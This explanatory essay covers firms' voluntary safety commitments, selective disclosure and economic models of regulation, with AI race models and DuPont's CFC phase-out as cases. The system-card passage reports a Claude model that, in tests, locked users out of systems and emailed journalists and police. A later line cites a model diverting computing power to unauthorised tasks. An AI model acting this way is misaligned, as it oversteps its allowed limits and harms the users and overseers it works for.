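# Voluntary safety commitments, expected regulation and selective disclosure as a competitive strategy

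## Why a firm might act on safety before the law requires it

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a firm to do something about safety that no law yet requires. Chemical makers, tobacco companies and supermarkets have made such promises, and since 2023 so have the leading developers of artificial intelligence. Often the firms had reason to expect a binding rule on the same matter. Acting early costs money, but it may lead to a weaker law, a law that suits the firm, or a head start over competitors when the law takes effect.

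*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that a head start on safety could give a commercial advantage to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If AI legislation becomes stricter, companies that can quickly show they comply will be well placed to take market share from those that cannot. A company that expects this has a reason to keep its safety methods private in the meantime, because publishing everything immediately would help less careful competitors catch up. The post uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping safety research unpublished for commercial reasons.

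This is a theory about incentives, as its author acknowledges. Based on what several insiders say, the author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal, but is much less confident about why. Lack of time probably explains much of this. Companies may also withhold research because they worry that publishing a safety technique would make other companies' models more capable.

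The strategy is profitable only if several things go right. The law must pass and require roughly what the firm already does; years of work on one kind of test are worth little if legislators require another. Competitors must be unable to copy or buy the same ability before the deadline. Compliance must then lead to sales, either because regulators keep slower firms off the market or because customers leave them. Secrecy makes copying harder, but it also makes it harder to win customers, who cannot reward safety work they have never heard of. Publishing is itself a good way to build a reputation, a point conceded in a footnote to the post.

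A firm that wants both the reputation and the lead will therefore publish some things and keep others back. That is selective disclosure: publishing some of what a firm knows about risk or safety and withholding the rest, by choice. Every published word may be true. (In finance the same phrase usually means something else, namely telling some investors what the public does not yet know.)

Frontier AI companies disclose mainly through two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Low scores are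 unsurprising in such a young field, but vague wording is a separate problem. The frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the companies also decide what counts as safe, judge their own performance and revise the policies unilaterally.

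The other document is the system card, which a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Candid reporting in a system card can draw bad press. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 reported that the model, in test scenarios where its users were committing serious wrongdoing, would sometimes lock them out of computer systems or send mass emails to journalists and the police. One commenter on the LessWrong post recalled a run of hostile news stories and thought the press had punished Anthropic for publishing what others did not. Another blamed the company's marketing, which they thought had made the behaviour look intended.

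### The motives

How a firm behaves before a law exists depends heavily on the regulatory threat, which is how likely firms think lawmakers are to adopt a binding rule if the firms do nothing. This belief can be wrong, and outsiders can rarely observe it. They see bills, consultations and campaigns, and have to guess how a firm's board interpreted them.

A firm that expects regulation may try to forestall it by acting voluntarily, so that lawmakers pass no law, or pass a weaker or later one. Malhotra (2019), writing for Stanford's business school, gives the example of JUUL, a maker of nicotine vaping devices, which restricted shop sales of its sweet and fruity flavours. Malhotra interprets this as an attempt to prevent stricter regulation, such as a ban on all flavoured products.

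Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether this can work. They asked environmental activists, political officials and ordinary citizens how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described a voluntary industry programme and asked again. The programme was either ambitious (containers with 70% recycled content) or modest (30%), and either all companies or only half took part. In the researchers' simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when industry did nothing, 16% when every company made the modest promise, and 4% when every company made the ambitious one. The share of companies taking part mattered more than the ambition of the promise. These are survey answers and simulations, and a real legislature hears from many other people. But the result matters for the head-start theory, because a firm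 that hopes to forestall a law wants its competitors to join in, while one that hopes to profit from the law wants them to lag behind.

Other firms expect a law and try to shape it. Alcoa, the aluminium company, cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level and then decided to testify in favour of a mandatory climate law. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* reports that Randy Overbey, the head of Alcoa's energy division, said it was particularly important for such a law to take past progress into account when allocating emission permits. Cuts already made would then become an asset. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains an advantage by supporting a rule that costs its competitors more than itself.

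A firm with no hope of influencing the law may still act early to be ready for it. It can then train staff and change its products at its own pace, while others do so in a hurry. The LessWrong argument is a version of this motive that adds secrecy. Preparing for a law and trying to forestall it can look identical from outside, but money spent on preparing earns a return only if the law passes, which is the outcome a forestalling firm wants to prevent.

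A firm may also act on safety to attract customers, staff or investors, though Malhotra notes evidence that consumers care mostly about price and little about corporate responsibility. A commenter under the LessWrong post, speaking as an AI customer, saw no reason to care about catastrophic risk from a particular supplier, because all of humanity shares the added danger and the customer bears only a tiny part of it, much as with carbon emissions. The commenter added that a customer who did care would want the supplier to publish its safety research, since other companies could then use it for free. The poster replied that everyday and catastrophic failures are hard to separate. For example, a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is a warning sign for the world and also adds to the customer's bill. The commenter accepted the example. If the poster is right, customers may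 reward some safety work, mainly the part that also makes a product more reliable.

Finally, managers may believe their product is dangerous and want it to do less harm. Competition can make acting on that concern expensive. In a model described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm shifts effort from safety to speed as more firms enter the race.

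### One supermarket ban, several motives

In January 2018 the British supermarket chain Waitrose announced that it would stop selling energy drinks to children under 16. The ban covered drinks with more than 150 milligrams of caffeine per litre, which the law already required to carry a label saying that they were not recommended for children. Waitrose said it was "choosing to proactively act on that guidance", and cited widespread public concern. Seven other chains followed, with bans due to start in March, according to WGBH's *U.K. Supermarkets to Ban Energy Drinks for Shoppers Under 16* (2018). The chef Jamie Oliver had been campaigning on television for a ban, a teachers' union blamed the drinks for bad behaviour in school, and public health researchers were calling for legislation.

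Later that year a parliamentary committee asked the retailers, by then nine counting the pharmacy chain Boots, whether the government should turn their voluntary ban into law. All nine had adopted the same age limit, but the UK Parliament's *Energy drinks and children* records differing answers. Tesco, Asda and Morrisons wanted a law. Aldi did not, and called the voluntary approach the quickest and most effective way to bring about change. Waitrose, the first to adopt the ban, and Sainsbury's declined to comment on government policy. The Co-op and Boots said they would carry out whatever the government chose.

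The retailers also differed on the age limit. Boots would have supported 18, but Tesco asked the government to keep to 16 so that shops already enforcing the ban would not have to retrain staff and explain a new rule to customers.

This one act is consistent with nearly every motive. A firm trying to forestall a law would give Aldi's answer, but so would a firm that sincerely thought legislation was slow. Tesco's request was a small attempt to shape the rules, and it would have saved Tesco money. Waitrose cited both children's health and public opinion in the same sentence. The answers to the committee don't settle what the firms were thinking in January, because the firms gave them after the government had opened a consultation, when each answer was itself a strategic act. An observer who saw only the notice at the till could not have told which motive was behind it.

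### Five questions to ask of any case

If motive is this hard to establish, it makes sense to start with what outsiders can check. The same five questions apply to a chemical company in the 1980s and an AI company in 2026, and the energy drinks ban shows roughly what an answer looks like.

1. What did the firm promise or publish, and what did it keep back? The second half is much the harder, since withheld material tends to surface only through leaks, lawsuits or late publication. The supermarkets had no method worth hiding. Any shop that sells alcohol knows how to ask for proof of age, so their case can say something about being ready early and nothing about secrecy.

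2. What rule did it expect? When Waitrose moved, campaigners wanted a law, but the government did not publish its consultation until August. The retailers were responding to pressure and to a possibility.

3. What rule came, and did the firm shape it? The voluntary ban did not prevent a law. Officials planned the statutory version to match existing voluntary practice where possible, to reduce the burden on retailers, as they explain in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Banning the sale of high-caffeine energy drinks to children* (2025). In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care confirmed the ban for England, with the age limit and the caffeine threshold that the supermarkets had used since 2018. Tesco got the rule it had asked for. Whether the asking made any difference is another matter, given that the voluntary ban was there for officials to copy.

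4. Did the firm gain against its rivals, and by what measure? Market share, profit, share price and avoided costs can all give different answers, and so can the choice of starting point. While the energy drinks ban was voluntary, the shops that observed it risked losing sales to shops that did not. In a survey of December 2024, 70% of pupils aged 11 to 16 still said that children their age could buy the drinks easily. A law that binds everyone removes that handicap, which is what Tesco meant by a level playing field, but removing a handicap is less than winning an advantage. The Department of Health and Social Care expected no significant effect on competition between retailers, on the assumption that a child refused an energy drink will in nine cases out of ten buy another soft drink in the same shop. It did allow that some children might drift from small convenience stores to larger shops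 once the small ones had to refuse them as well. That would favour the early movers slightly. It is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured it.

5. What else could explain the outcome? More than eight years passed between Waitrose's announcement and the government's final decision, and it is tempting to credit the voluntary ban with the delay. But the parliamentary committee had concluded in 2018 that the scientific evidence alone did not justify a statutory ban. The government proposed one anyway in 2019, and 93% of those who answered its consultation supported restricting sales to under-16s; no action followed, as Fuse's *Government confirms ban on high-caffeine energy drinks for under-16s* recounts. The law came back after the Labour Party put it in its 2024 election manifesto. Weak evidence, a change of government and the supermarkets' own conduct could each account for part of the wait,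 and the record does not show how much.

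## Economic models of early commitment and selective disclosure

The supermarkets could have had almost any motive for their energy drinks ban. Economists have built models of several of these motives and identified the conditions under which each would make an early move profitable. Outsiders can check some of these conditions, such as whether a rule would cost competitors more than the firm that asks for it. Most of the older models come from environmental economics, where acting on safety means abatement, or cutting pollution.

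### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Each small firm takes the market price as given and produces until one more unit would cost more than it earns. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers.

Suppose a new rule makes every unit more expensive for the small firms to produce. They produce less, some of their customers turn to the dominant firm, and it can charge more for the same output. The rule may raise the dominant firm's own costs too. It still gains if the price goes up by more than its average cost per unit, which happens when

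rise in own average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and *s* is the dominant firm's share of the market. The elasticity *e* measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and the elasticity *f* measures how sharply the small firms expand their output. With a market share of one half, *e* at 1 and *f* at 2, the right-hand side is half the rise in rivals' marginal cost. A rule that adds 10 to rivals' marginal cost is then profitable for the dominant firm if it adds less than 5 to that firm's average cost. If customers are more sensitive to price, with *e* at 3, the limit falls to 2.5.

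Salop and Scheffman compare raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to ruin a competitor and hopes to earn the money back later. Raising a rival's costs requires no initial loss, and it works even if the rival stays in business. They give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

Where newcomers cannot easily enter and customers have few alternatives, a rule can raise the price by more than it raises average cost, which increases profits across the industry. A firm's good results after a new law are therefore weak evidence that it beat its competitors.

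Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the theory of raising rivals' costs traditionally dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. Many safety costs are fixed. A company that tests an AI model before release pays for the test once, however many customers it has. Fixed costs do not make an additional unit more expensive to produce. Large fixed costs instead affect the price by driving some small firms out of the market and discouraging others from entering.

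In these models, the dominant firm can choose the rule. In practice, it has to persuade a legislature, which also hears from people who want the law for other reasons.

### Keeping the law away

Citizens who want a law have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby, which takes time and money. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) shows how firms can take advantage of this. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to citizens and a successful campaign for it would cost them 4. If firms do nothing, citizens will campaign and gain 6 overall. But if firms voluntarily make improvements worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The industry has then prevented the law by doing about 60% of what it would have required, and citizens are about as well off as if they had campaigned successfully.

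The firms must offer more when campaigning is cheaper. If a campaign cost 2, they would have to deliver improvements worth 8, and if it cost 12, they could safely do nothing. The improvements also have to be hard to undo, since citizens who expect firms to reverse them have good reason to keep campaigning.

Sometimes firms negotiate with the regulator instead. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) developed a model of such talks that de Vries (2011) calls seminal in *On Coordination of Abatement*. In a simple example, a law requiring 10 units of abatement has a 50% chance of passing, and each unit would cost the firm 1.2 under the law but only 1 under a more flexible voluntary agreement. Without an agreement, the firm can expect to pay 6 and the regulator can expect 5 units of abatement, so any agreement on between 5 and 6 units leaves both better off. If the law's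 chance of passing rises to 80%, the range rises to between 8 and 9.6 units.

In Segerson and Miceli's working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), an agreement that benefits both sides always exists when there is a single firm, and a higher chance of legislation generally leads to more abatement. De Vries notes that this assumes both sides can gain by avoiding legislation. In the example, if the agreement saved no money, the range would shrink to a single point.

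When several firms face the threat of a law, each would prefer that the others do the work needed to prevent it, because all of them avoid the law if enough is done. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a collective target, and found that some firms still have an incentive to take part.

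These models take the regulatory threat as given, but firms also lobby to influence it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the chance of a law as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby, and finds that an agreement that improves welfare still emerges. Lyon (2000) is less optimistic in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, arguing that governments may turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has made environmental taxes impossible, so a programme can exist where there is hardly any threat of regulation.

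### Inviting the law in

A firm may stand to profit from a strict law that lawmakers hesitate to pass because they fear compliance would be too expensive. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) asked whether a firm can remove that fear by complying before any law requires it to.

In the model, two firms choose between a dirty technology and a cleaner, more costly one. Only the firms know how costly the clean technology is. One firm, the leader, is better at using the clean technology than the other. The government wants what is best for society, so it would require the clean technology if it knew the cost was low and leave the firms alone if it knew the cost was high. At the start, it thinks a high cost is likely enough that it does not regulate.

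The government has no reason to believe the leader if it simply announces that compliance is cheap. The leader would gain from the law whether or not this were true, because the law would hurt its competitor more. The leader therefore needs a costly signal, an action that is believable because it would be too expensive for a firm without the claimed quality.

In an example with invented profits, the leader earns 10 a year while both firms use the dirty technology. If the clean technology is cheap, switching alone reduces the leader's profit to 8 this year, and a law next year would raise it to 13, so the leader loses 2 to gain 3. If the clean technology is expensive, switching alone reduces the profit to 5, and the law would raise it only to 11, so the leader would lose 5 to gain 1. Only a leader with low costs will switch early, so a government that sees the switch can infer that costs are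 low, and it passes the law.

The signal fails if imitating it costs too little. A high-cost leader that lost only 0.5 by switching would also switch, and the government would learn nothing. Denicolò also finds that firms may overcomply even when tougher regulation is not socially desirable, so a firm's early compliance does not guarantee that the resulting rule is a good one.

In Maxwell and colleagues' model of forestalling, a firm that cleans up early makes a law less likely, whereas in Denicolò's model it makes one more likely. Innes and Sam (2008) list both effects among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts. A firm cannot benefit from both, because if it prepares for a law and then helps to forestall it, competitors that spent nothing avoid the law too.

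Whether voluntary action makes a law more or less likely probably depends on what is keeping lawmakers from passing one. If they worry about cost, one firm's success shows that the improvement is affordable. If they are about to act because the harm has become intolerable, reducing it gives them less reason to act. The number of firms that improve also matters. When a whole industry improves, there is little left for a law to do, which fits the weight that wide participation carried in the survey by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. When one firm improves alone, most of the harm continues, and the firm has shown that the harm can be avoided.

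Whether a law is tightened after firms overcomply is weak evidence of their motive. Denicolò cites evidence that overcompliance often precedes a tighter law, but concedes that the firms may have tried and failed to prevent the law, or that it might have been even stricter without their efforts. A firm's public request for stricter rules is better evidence, and Denicolò's examples of firms that made such requests include the chemical company DuPont. Economists have also tested these theories statistically, mostly on American pollution programmes.

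### Why firms might publish everything, and why they don't

A firm can also try to influence lawmakers and customers by publishing what it knows. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that under certain conditions all firms will disclose without a law requiring it, because silence looks so bad. Economists call this result unravelling.

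Suppose three firms sell products that score 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test. Customers know the three scores but not which firm has which, and they pay each firm an amount equal to the score they expect it to have. If all three stay silent, each gets the average, 60. The safest firm can get 90 instead by publishing its score. Customers then know that the two silent firms have 60 and 30, so they offer each of them 45. The middle firm now gains by publishing its 60, and customers can infer that the last firm scored 30 even if it stays silent.

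The argument holds only if publishing costs nothing, customers can verify what a firm publishes, and they know that a silent firm has something to publish. Customers must also be suspicious enough to draw the right conclusion from silence.

Robert Verrecchia dropped the first condition in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) and added a proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers because competitors can use what it discloses. If that cost is 20 in the example, the best firm still publishes and keeps 70 of its 90. The middle firm would keep only 40 of its 60, so it stays silent and collects 45. Customers can no longer tell it from the worst firm, which benefits because it also collects 45. At a proprietary cost of 50, even the best firm would stay silent. Silence may therefore mean either a bad result or a good one that is too useful to competitors to disclose.

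Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that firms can hide bad news even when disclosure is free, provided that outsiders do not know whether there is any news. Suppose safety scores of 30, 60 and 90 are equally likely, and each firm has a 50% chance of having run the test. A firm that scored 30 can stay silent and pass for one that never tested. Customers will pay a silent firm 52.5, the average over untested firms and those hiding a 30. That is less than 60, so firms with the two better scores publish. If 90% of firms run the test, customers will pay a silent firm only 37.5. In this setting, a rule that required every firm to run the test, and made it public knowledge that they had, would also reveal the results.

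A firm with many results can also publish only the good ones. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled this in *Greenwash* (2011), where a company decides what to reveal about its environmental record and an activist group may audit it and punish it for omissions. For example, if publishing only the favourable half of its record is worth 10 to a company and exposure would cost it 40, selective disclosure is profitable whenever the chance of an audit is below 25%. More auditing can reduce the amount of information published, because a company that fears punishment for partial disclosure may disclose nothing. In the model, selective disclosure is most tempting for companies with middling records.

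The point about auditing applies fairly strongly to safety frameworks and system cards, because an AI company chooses many of the tests it reports and outsiders often cannot tell which other tests it ran.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm can prepare for a possible safety law at a cost of 3. If the law passes, an unprepared firm pays 2 to catch up, while a prepared firm pays nothing more and takes business worth 4 from unprepared rivals. The probability that the law passes is 0.4, but it rises to 0.6 if the firm publishes evidence that the risk is real and that companies can address it. If the firm also publishes its method, rivals copy it and the gain of 4 disappears.

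| What the firm does | Chance of the law | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | −(0.4 × 2) | −0.8 |
| Prepares silently | 0.4 | −3 + (0.4 × 4) | −1.4 |
| Prepares, publishes the evidence but not the method | 0.6 | −3 + (0.6 × 4) | −0.6 |
| Prepares, publishes both | 0.6 | −3 + 0 | −3.0 |

Selective disclosure has the highest payoff by a small margin. Every payoff is negative, so the firm would be best off if the law had never been considered.

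If publishing the evidence raises the law's probability only to 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, selective disclosure yields −1.0 and the firm should do nothing. The break-even probability is 0.55. Few companies could estimate their influence on a legislature that precisely, so two sensible boards could reach different decisions from the same facts.

Silent preparation, the pure form of safety hoarding, looks like a poor choice here because the law is unlikely. If the law's probability is above 0.5 without any help from the firm, preparing silently beats doing nothing. At 0.7, preparing silently has a payoff of −0.2, compared with −1.4 for doing nothing. Silent preparation therefore makes most sense for a firm that expects the law to pass anyway.

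A fifth choice is to forestall the law. Suppose the firm makes a modest public promise that costs 0.3 and cuts the law's probability to 0.1. An unprepared firm then expects −0.5, which is better than any result in the table. For a firm that has already prepared, the same promise would be a mistake, because it would reduce the expected gain from the law from 1.6 to 0.4. Preparation changes what a firm wants from lawmakers, because each extra 0.1 of probability costs an unprepared firm 0.2 but is worth 0.4 to a prepared one.

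The example makes selective disclosure look better than it should in at least two ways. It assumes that lawmakers believe a firm that says the risk is manageable but will not explain how. Denicolò's leader also had trouble being believed, and had to back its claim with expensive action. An outside auditor who confirmed the results without revealing the method might also convince lawmakers. The example also assumes that rivals ignore the evidence. If they read it and start preparing, so that the gain falls from 4 to 3, the payoff drops to −1.2. A warning may also make rivals speed up, a possibility discussed later in connection with Anthropic's warning about its model Claude Mythos Preview.

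In the other direction, the table gives a firm that publishes everything no credit for the reputation it may gain.

### Models of the AI race

The older models leave out the risk that one company's accident could ruin everybody, which people in AI talk about constantly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on this risk. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. Competition shifts resources towards speed, and beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as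 well take part and hope to win, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

In this setting, if one company credibly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. Firms may support common rules for the same reason. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that calls for industry-wide rules need not be public-minded, since such rules reduce the pressure on firms to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

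The raising-rivals'-costs model does not include this motive for supporting regulation. The firm gains because the rule binds every firm, including itself, and it would gain even if the rule cost them all the same. An AI company's support for a law is therefore poor evidence that it expects to take business from less careful competitors. The result depends on the assumptions that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe harms firms whether or not they caused it. If a catastrophe harmed only the firm that caused it, a rival's caution would mainly be an opportunity to overtake that rival.

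Much depends on whether a commitment is credible. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic, when asked, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety research could catch up, and other company leaders voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

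In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would slow down without any law or contract. In their model, safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. When the leading company's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible. Each company watches the other and can speed up or pause at any time. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and both hold back, because each would rather keep its profits than risk losing them by racing. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

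Withholding information about capabilities undermines the mutual caution that a public commitment is meant to encourage. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies whose internal systems stay hidden until they deploy them. The longer the systems stay hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival notices, and the stronger the temptation to cheat. The model doesn't cover withholding safety methods, because it assumes that safety progress comes from outside the companies and that neither can speed it up.

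*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models two developers racing towards a large prize. Working safely costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while working unsafely is free and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. A developer that wins by working unsafely has some probability of a disaster in which it loses everything. When *s* is 2 and that probability is above about 83%, developers choose safety unprompted. If it is below 50%, the group does better overall if developers work unsafely. Between those figures, the group would be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe developers do better individually and others copy them.

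Punishing every unsafe developer would fix the problem in the middle range, but it would also stifle useful risk-taking when the danger is low, and regulators often cannot tell in advance which situation they are in. Han and colleagues therefore modelled a commitment that developers can choose to make, which takes effect only if both sides accept it. Developers who decline may take risks freely, while those who commit and then cheat are slowed down by a penalty from the other developer or an institution. This arrangement produced socially beneficial outcomes across the range of short races they studied, but a purely voluntary promise, without the penalty, was not enough.

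The vague wording of many safety frameworks would be hard to sanction in this way. The model's conclusion that those who refuse to commit can be tolerated also depends on the assumption that only the risk-taker loses its winnings in a disaster, which does not fit catastrophic risk. If the damage fell on everyone, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, honest refusal to be safe would be much more harmful.

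Being first may also be worth less than these models suppose. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause companies to deploy too early, but that some may wait in order to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. There is little experimental evidence to settle such questions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found, in an exploratory analysis, that players' position in the race and their opponents' behaviour influenced how much risk they took. The experiment did not test commitments or transparency, which the paper lists among possible extensions.

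### Rules for developers and rules for their customers

The effects of a safety law depend heavily on whom it will bind. A hospital or law firm usually buys access to a general-purpose model and adapts it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds such a model and specialists who then improve it for their own fields. Each spends money on performance and safety, and they share the revenue. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety before anyone invests.

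A weak minimum that applies only to specialists can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. To illustrate the paper's mechanism with invented figures, suppose that without a rule the developer would supply 6 units of safety and the specialist would add 4. The regulator then requires the specialist to bring the product up to 8. The developer can now cut its contribution to 2, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference, and the product ends up at 8 instead of 10. A suitable rule on both parties makes the product safer than it would be without one. Each can invest knowing that the other will not shirk, and both can earn more than they would without the rule.

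A frontier AI company that expects the law to regulate its customers has a reason to do less on safety, so expecting regulation may not make companies do more.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. In the paper's model, competing downstream businesses lose money when accidents happen, and they bargain with a single AI provider over the fee for access. Safer AI commands a higher fee, so the provider has some reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. But it captures only part of the value it creates, so it may invest too little. Competition generally drives the downstream businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

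The two models give different results for weak rules because they make different assumptions about how the customer responds. In Tsoy's model, each business has a target level of safety that makes commercial sense for it, and it adds to what the provider supplies until it reaches that level. A legal minimum below the target changes nothing. A minimum above the target raises safety or leaves it unchanged, although a very strict rule could make businesses give up on AI or drive the provider from the market. Tsoy attributes the backfiring of weak rules in Laufer and colleagues' model to its simplified costs and its lack of competition and bargaining among the businesses involved.

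Tsoy's results apply to everyday failures such as bad advice or offensive output, not to catastrophic risks, and they assume that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. More importantly for the head-start theory, both papers' main models contain only one general-purpose developer. Because that developer has no rivals, neither model can show whether a strict law would move customers from a careless AI company to a careful one.

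## DuPont and the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. They do not burn, they are not very toxic, and they were cheap to make. The American company DuPont, which sold them under the name Freon, was the world's largest producer. It opposed restrictions on CFCs for more than a decade, then supported an international treaty to limit them, and in 1988 promised to stop making them altogether. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont changed sides because it expected to earn more from the substitutes. (This is James Maxwell, not the John Maxwell who modelled self-regulation.)

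### A promise with a condition

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

In 1972 DuPont invited other producers to discuss where the chemicals went, and 19 companies set up a research panel that eventually spent at least $20 million, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. But when Molina and Rowland later published their hypothesis, a DuPont vice president told Congress that it was "purely speculative", as Multinational Monitor (1990) reports. DuPont asked lawmakers to wait two or three years for better science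 and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. The promise required no immediate action and left open who would decide whether the research was credible.

Some customers gave up CFCs before the law required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them in its aerosols. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978, but most European governments did not, and producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and France's Atochem went on supplying aerosol makers. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that the American ban cost DuPont and other US producers 20% of the global market. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, and for more than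 a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the restrictions to other uses, and DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to oppose the proposal.

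The threat of regulation then faded. The National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that all the other producers also stopped theirs within a year. This is consistent with DuPont having funded the research because it expected a law, and stopping when it no longer did.

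### From the ozone hole to the phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Existing models had predicted a slow decline, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. But the "ozone hole" alarmed the public, and by 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up. Joseph Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, believed the US would impose strict regulation unless the industry acted to prevent it.

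In June 1986 Steed and Mac McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, began to model what would happen if CFC production kept growing. In almost every scenario, ozone fell significantly. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

In September DuPont published a position statement. The company still saw no immediate danger from current emissions, but said that the main scientific questions could take decades to resolve and that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" in the meantime. It supported a United Nations protocol to do so, and said that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, given the right incentives.

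In 1979 DuPont had said that developing any of the substitutes would take ten years of research. According to Parson's account in Grist, the company had done no more research since then. The new estimate of five years was conditional on incentives, but it still gave regulators an argument for going well beyond the freeze that DuPont wanted.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The original control measures, officially set out in UNEP's *Article 2*, halve CFC use from July 1998, though Maxwell and Briscoe give the date as 2000. Governments tightened the schedule in 1990 (UNEP, *Annex I*, 1990) and again in 1992 (EPA, *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*).

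| Agreement | Permitted CFC consumption in developed countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

DuPont had not asked for a 50% cut. Parson says that DuPont and other American producers protested throughout the negotiations that they had agreed only to something like a freeze, and felt they were being punished for a good deed. DuPont eventually supported the treaty, but would have preferred a transition of 20 or 30 years.

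On 22 February 1988, three US senators challenged DuPont to keep its promise from the 1970s. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not yet point to a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, Heckert told the senators on 24 March that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely, but he gave no date.

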